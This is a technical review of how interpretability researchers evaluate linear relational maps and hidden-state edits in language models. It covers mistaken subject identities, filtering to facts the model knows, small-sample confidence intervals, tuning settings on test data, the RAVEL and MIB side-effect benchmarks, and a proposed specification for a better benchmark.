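The Relations dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor. Rohweder and colleagues applied their entity lens, which shows what a subject evokes when the prompt names no relation, and the top token was "whistlebl". They trace this to Thommessen, a law firm known for digital whistleblowing. Another actor's surname evoked a rabbi. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens gave "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

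These mix-ups tend to make scores too low. If a map correctly reads the properties of a law firm from the hidden state at "Thommessen", scoring against the true answer would count this as a failure of linearity, although the map worked and it was the model that failed to identify the subject. Faithfulness is less affected, because the map and the model may make the same mistake. They will still disagree if the rest of the prompt leads the model to answer about an actor while the subject's hidden state represents the firm. Rohweder and colleagues give examples but no count, so the size of the effect is unknown.

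Rohweder and colleagues recommend counting such cases separately. One could also try writing "the actor Rolf Thommessen", except in the occupation relation, where "actor" would give away the answer.

### Scoring only the facts a model knows

Each model is tested only on the pairs it answers correctly, so different models are tested on different facts. For GPT-J, 5,474 of the dataset's 11,089 pairs remain. For people's mothers, about 84 pairs remain for GPT-2 XL, 183 for GPT-J and 614 for LLaMA-13B. Comparing models on different facts probably favours the weaker ones, since they tend to answer only the most famous facts correctly, and maps work better for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text.

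Within a single model, it is less clear which way filtering biases the score. Filtering removes obscure facts, which should raise the score. But it also removes wrong answers, and some of these may be common answers that the model gives when it hasn't learned the fact. Even a poor map could reproduce those, so removing them would lower the score.

There is still a good case for filtering out facts the model gets wrong. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does so because it focuses on why models succeed and because methods may be biased in different ways when the model is wrong. Filtering also makes edits easier to interpret. If a model does not know that Tokyo is in Asia, replacing Paris's continent with Tokyo's should not produce "Asia", and that failure does not show whether the edit worked.

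Rohweder and colleagues avoid the filter by scoring every subject against whatever the model answers. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, also take their targets from the model's own answers, including wrong ones. They train a subspace (a small set of directions in the hidden state) so that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer in a specified way. On science questions, this subspace tracked the model's answers better than one trained on the correct answers.

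The two approaches measure different things, so a benchmark should report results from both. To compare models, it should also report scores on only the facts that all the models recall correctly.

### How much can 24 countries show?

Eight of the 47 relations have only 19 to 24 pairs. For capitals, 87.5% faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B means 21 of 24 countries, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of 69% to 96%. Sixteen of the 24 countries were used as examples in the prompt or to estimate the map. If the map got seven of the other eight right, the interval for those eight alone would be 53% to 98%.

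Hernandez and colleagues average over 24 random draws, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of examples. But all the draws come from the same 24 countries, so the average is no more informative about other countries than a single draw would be.

Small samples make scores noisier but don't bias them in either direction. They are enough to detect large differences. The map for currencies was faithful for 12 of 30 countries (40%, with an interval of 25% to 58%), so capitals clearly do better. But the samples are too small to rank capitals above, say, the countries of landmarks, which scored 80%. More data on capitals would be easy to find, since the function-vector collection already lists 197 countries with their capitals. A score of 87.5% on those would have an interval of 82% to 91%.

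### Choosing the settings on the test items

For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues pick the best of 36 combinations of layer and scaling constant β, using the same subjects on which they report faithfulness. This inflates the scores, especially for relations with few subjects. If all 36 combinations had a true faithfulness of 50% and made independent errors, the best would score 71% on average by luck with 24 subjects, and about 54% with 800. Real combinations make many of the same errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but this selection probably causes some of the variation among small relations.

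Hernandez and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of subjects to find the layer and rank that give the best edits, so their causality scores are probably somewhat too high. Their faithfulness scores are less affected, because they did not choose the layer to maximise faithfulness.

The usual fix is to split the subjects into three parts and use one to estimate the map, one to choose the settings and one to report the score. With 24 countries, this leaves very few for the score, which is another reason to collect more.

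### English prompts and small models

The Relations dataset uses English templates, and the main results about affine maps come from English prompts. A few other studies have tried prompts in languages such as Italian and French. If the maps depend on how often subjects and objects appear together, English results probably overstate how well the maps work in languages with less training text. Translating the triples would test this, because the facts would stay the same while the wording and the amount of training text changed.

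The models tested are also small. Hernandez and colleagues test models of up to 13 billion parameters and Rohweder and colleagues up to 27 billion, while the largest model in the main function-vector study has 70 billion. These methods need access to hidden states, which rules out commercial models whose weights are private. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that tracing causes in fine detail takes a prohibitive amount of computation above 100 billion parameters.

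Merullo and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues in 2026, ran offset tests on models above that size, but neither study estimated affine maps for those models.

Computing affine maps should be practical at that scale. A full Jacobian takes one pass through the model for each of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, but Rohweder and colleagues calculate only its product with the vectors they need, which takes a fixed number of passes. Their whole study of seven models takes about 35 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

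Results for larger models are hard to predict. Function vectors worked better in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J, but the map for chief executives did as badly in OLMo-3-7B as in the older GPT-J. A better test would run the same relations on several sizes of one model family, with the same filter and the same procedure for choosing settings.

### What else does an edit change?

When Hernandez and colleagues edit a model's hidden state for Miles Davis to make him a guitarist like Cat Stevens, they check only whether the model outputs "guitar". An edit that also gave him Cat Stevens's nationality and birthplace would count as a complete success. Their upper bound is such an edit, because it replaces the whole state.

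Causality scores overstate how precisely an edit targets one relation. The 99% score for capitals shows that the edited directions influence the capital, but the same edit might also change the country's language and currency. The edit uses only 68 of 4,096 directions, which makes a complete change of country less likely but does not rule it out.

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) to test for such side effects. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type has 50 to 150 prompt templates and four to six attributes, such as a city's country, language and time zone.

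The test swaps part of one hidden state for the same part of another. Let h be the state at "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of", and h′ the state at "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city". If P is the projection onto the subspace that supposedly encodes the continent, the new state is

h + P(h′ − h).

The model should now answer "Asia". If the prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French". RAVEL scores both requirements:

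- Cause is the share of swaps that give the target attribute its new value.
- Iso is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

An edit that does nothing has an Iso of 100% and a Cause of about zero, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. An edit that successfully replaced everything would also score about 50%, because its Cause would be about 100% and its Iso about zero, so only scores above that level are informative.

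The table shows Disentangle scores for Llama2-7B. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that swaps produce the desired new answer. The multi-task version also trains it so that those swaps leave other answers unchanged.

| What the method swaps | Entities not used in training | Templates not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, learned without labels | 48.6% | 46.8% |
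| Selected single dimensions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Subspace from DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace from multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The best method scores well above 50% but far from perfectly, and the scores are slightly inflated because Huang and colleagues chose the best layer using the test data. Several methods do no better than leaving the model unchanged. Ordinary DAS shows why side effects matter, since swapping the continent subspace it found also changed the city's time zone 62% of the time.

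Some side effects are reasonable inferences from the edit. A city that moved from Europe to Asia would have a different time zone, and a city in Japan cannot be in Europe. RAVEL counts these inferences as errors, so its Iso score can be too low. Some pairs of attributes may also be hard to separate in the model itself. All five supervised methods did poorly at separating country from language and latitude from longitude, despite their different training objectives.

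### RAVEL in a wider benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods for locating what a model uses to perform a task. It includes part of RAVEL, covering three attributes of cities: continent, country and language. Half the prompts ask about the edited attribute and half about another, so leaving the model unedited should again score about 50%. The benchmark has separate data for training and for choosing settings, and a private test set that researchers can't tune their methods on. It still excludes examples the model answers wrongly, although Mueller and colleagues suggest extending it to explain models' failures.

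*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to the benchmark. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1 8B at each method's best layer.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| Selected single dimensions | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |
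| DAS with an added non-linear function | 89% | 79% | 79% |

For countries, DAS covers only 28% of the distance between doing nothing and a perfect score, while the best entry covers 58%. The improvement is large, but Arad and colleagues warn that flexible non-linear methods, like powerful probes, can learn a feature that the model itself does not have. They call for more controls.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of hidden states into regions, each with its own centre and a few local directions, without using labels. On tasks from this benchmark, the method beat the selection of single dimensions in five of eight cases and was often competitive with DAS. An affine map uses the same matrix for every subject, so it could fail if different regions encode an attribute along different directions, even if the relation is close to linear within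 each region.

The comparisons by Huang and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues do not include inverted affine maps, so they don't show whether editing a country's capital with such a map leaves the country's language unchanged. RAVEL's scoring would suit that experiment well. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* also lists side-effect checks as essential when evaluating any method that steers a model.

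### A specification for a better benchmark

A benchmark that corrected these faults would need the following:

- At least 200 subjects per relation where that many exist, with a confidence interval for every score.
- Several relations for the same subjects, including close pairs such as capital and largest city.
- Scores for complete answers, with accepted spellings. Where a method can produce only one token, the benchmark should report the collapse rate for each model's tokenizer.
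- A check of which person or thing each model takes the subject to be, with mistaken identities counted separately.
- Faithfulness on all subjects, on those the model answers correctly, and on those that every compared model answers correctly.
- The score for always giving the model's most common answer, and for edits the score for doing nothing.
- Separate subjects for estimating maps, choosing settings and reporting results, with some of the last group kept private.
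- The same triples in several languages and wordings, tested on several sizes of model.
- Edit scores for both the intended change and the attributes that should stay the same, with logical consequences, such as a new continent after a change of country, scored separately.
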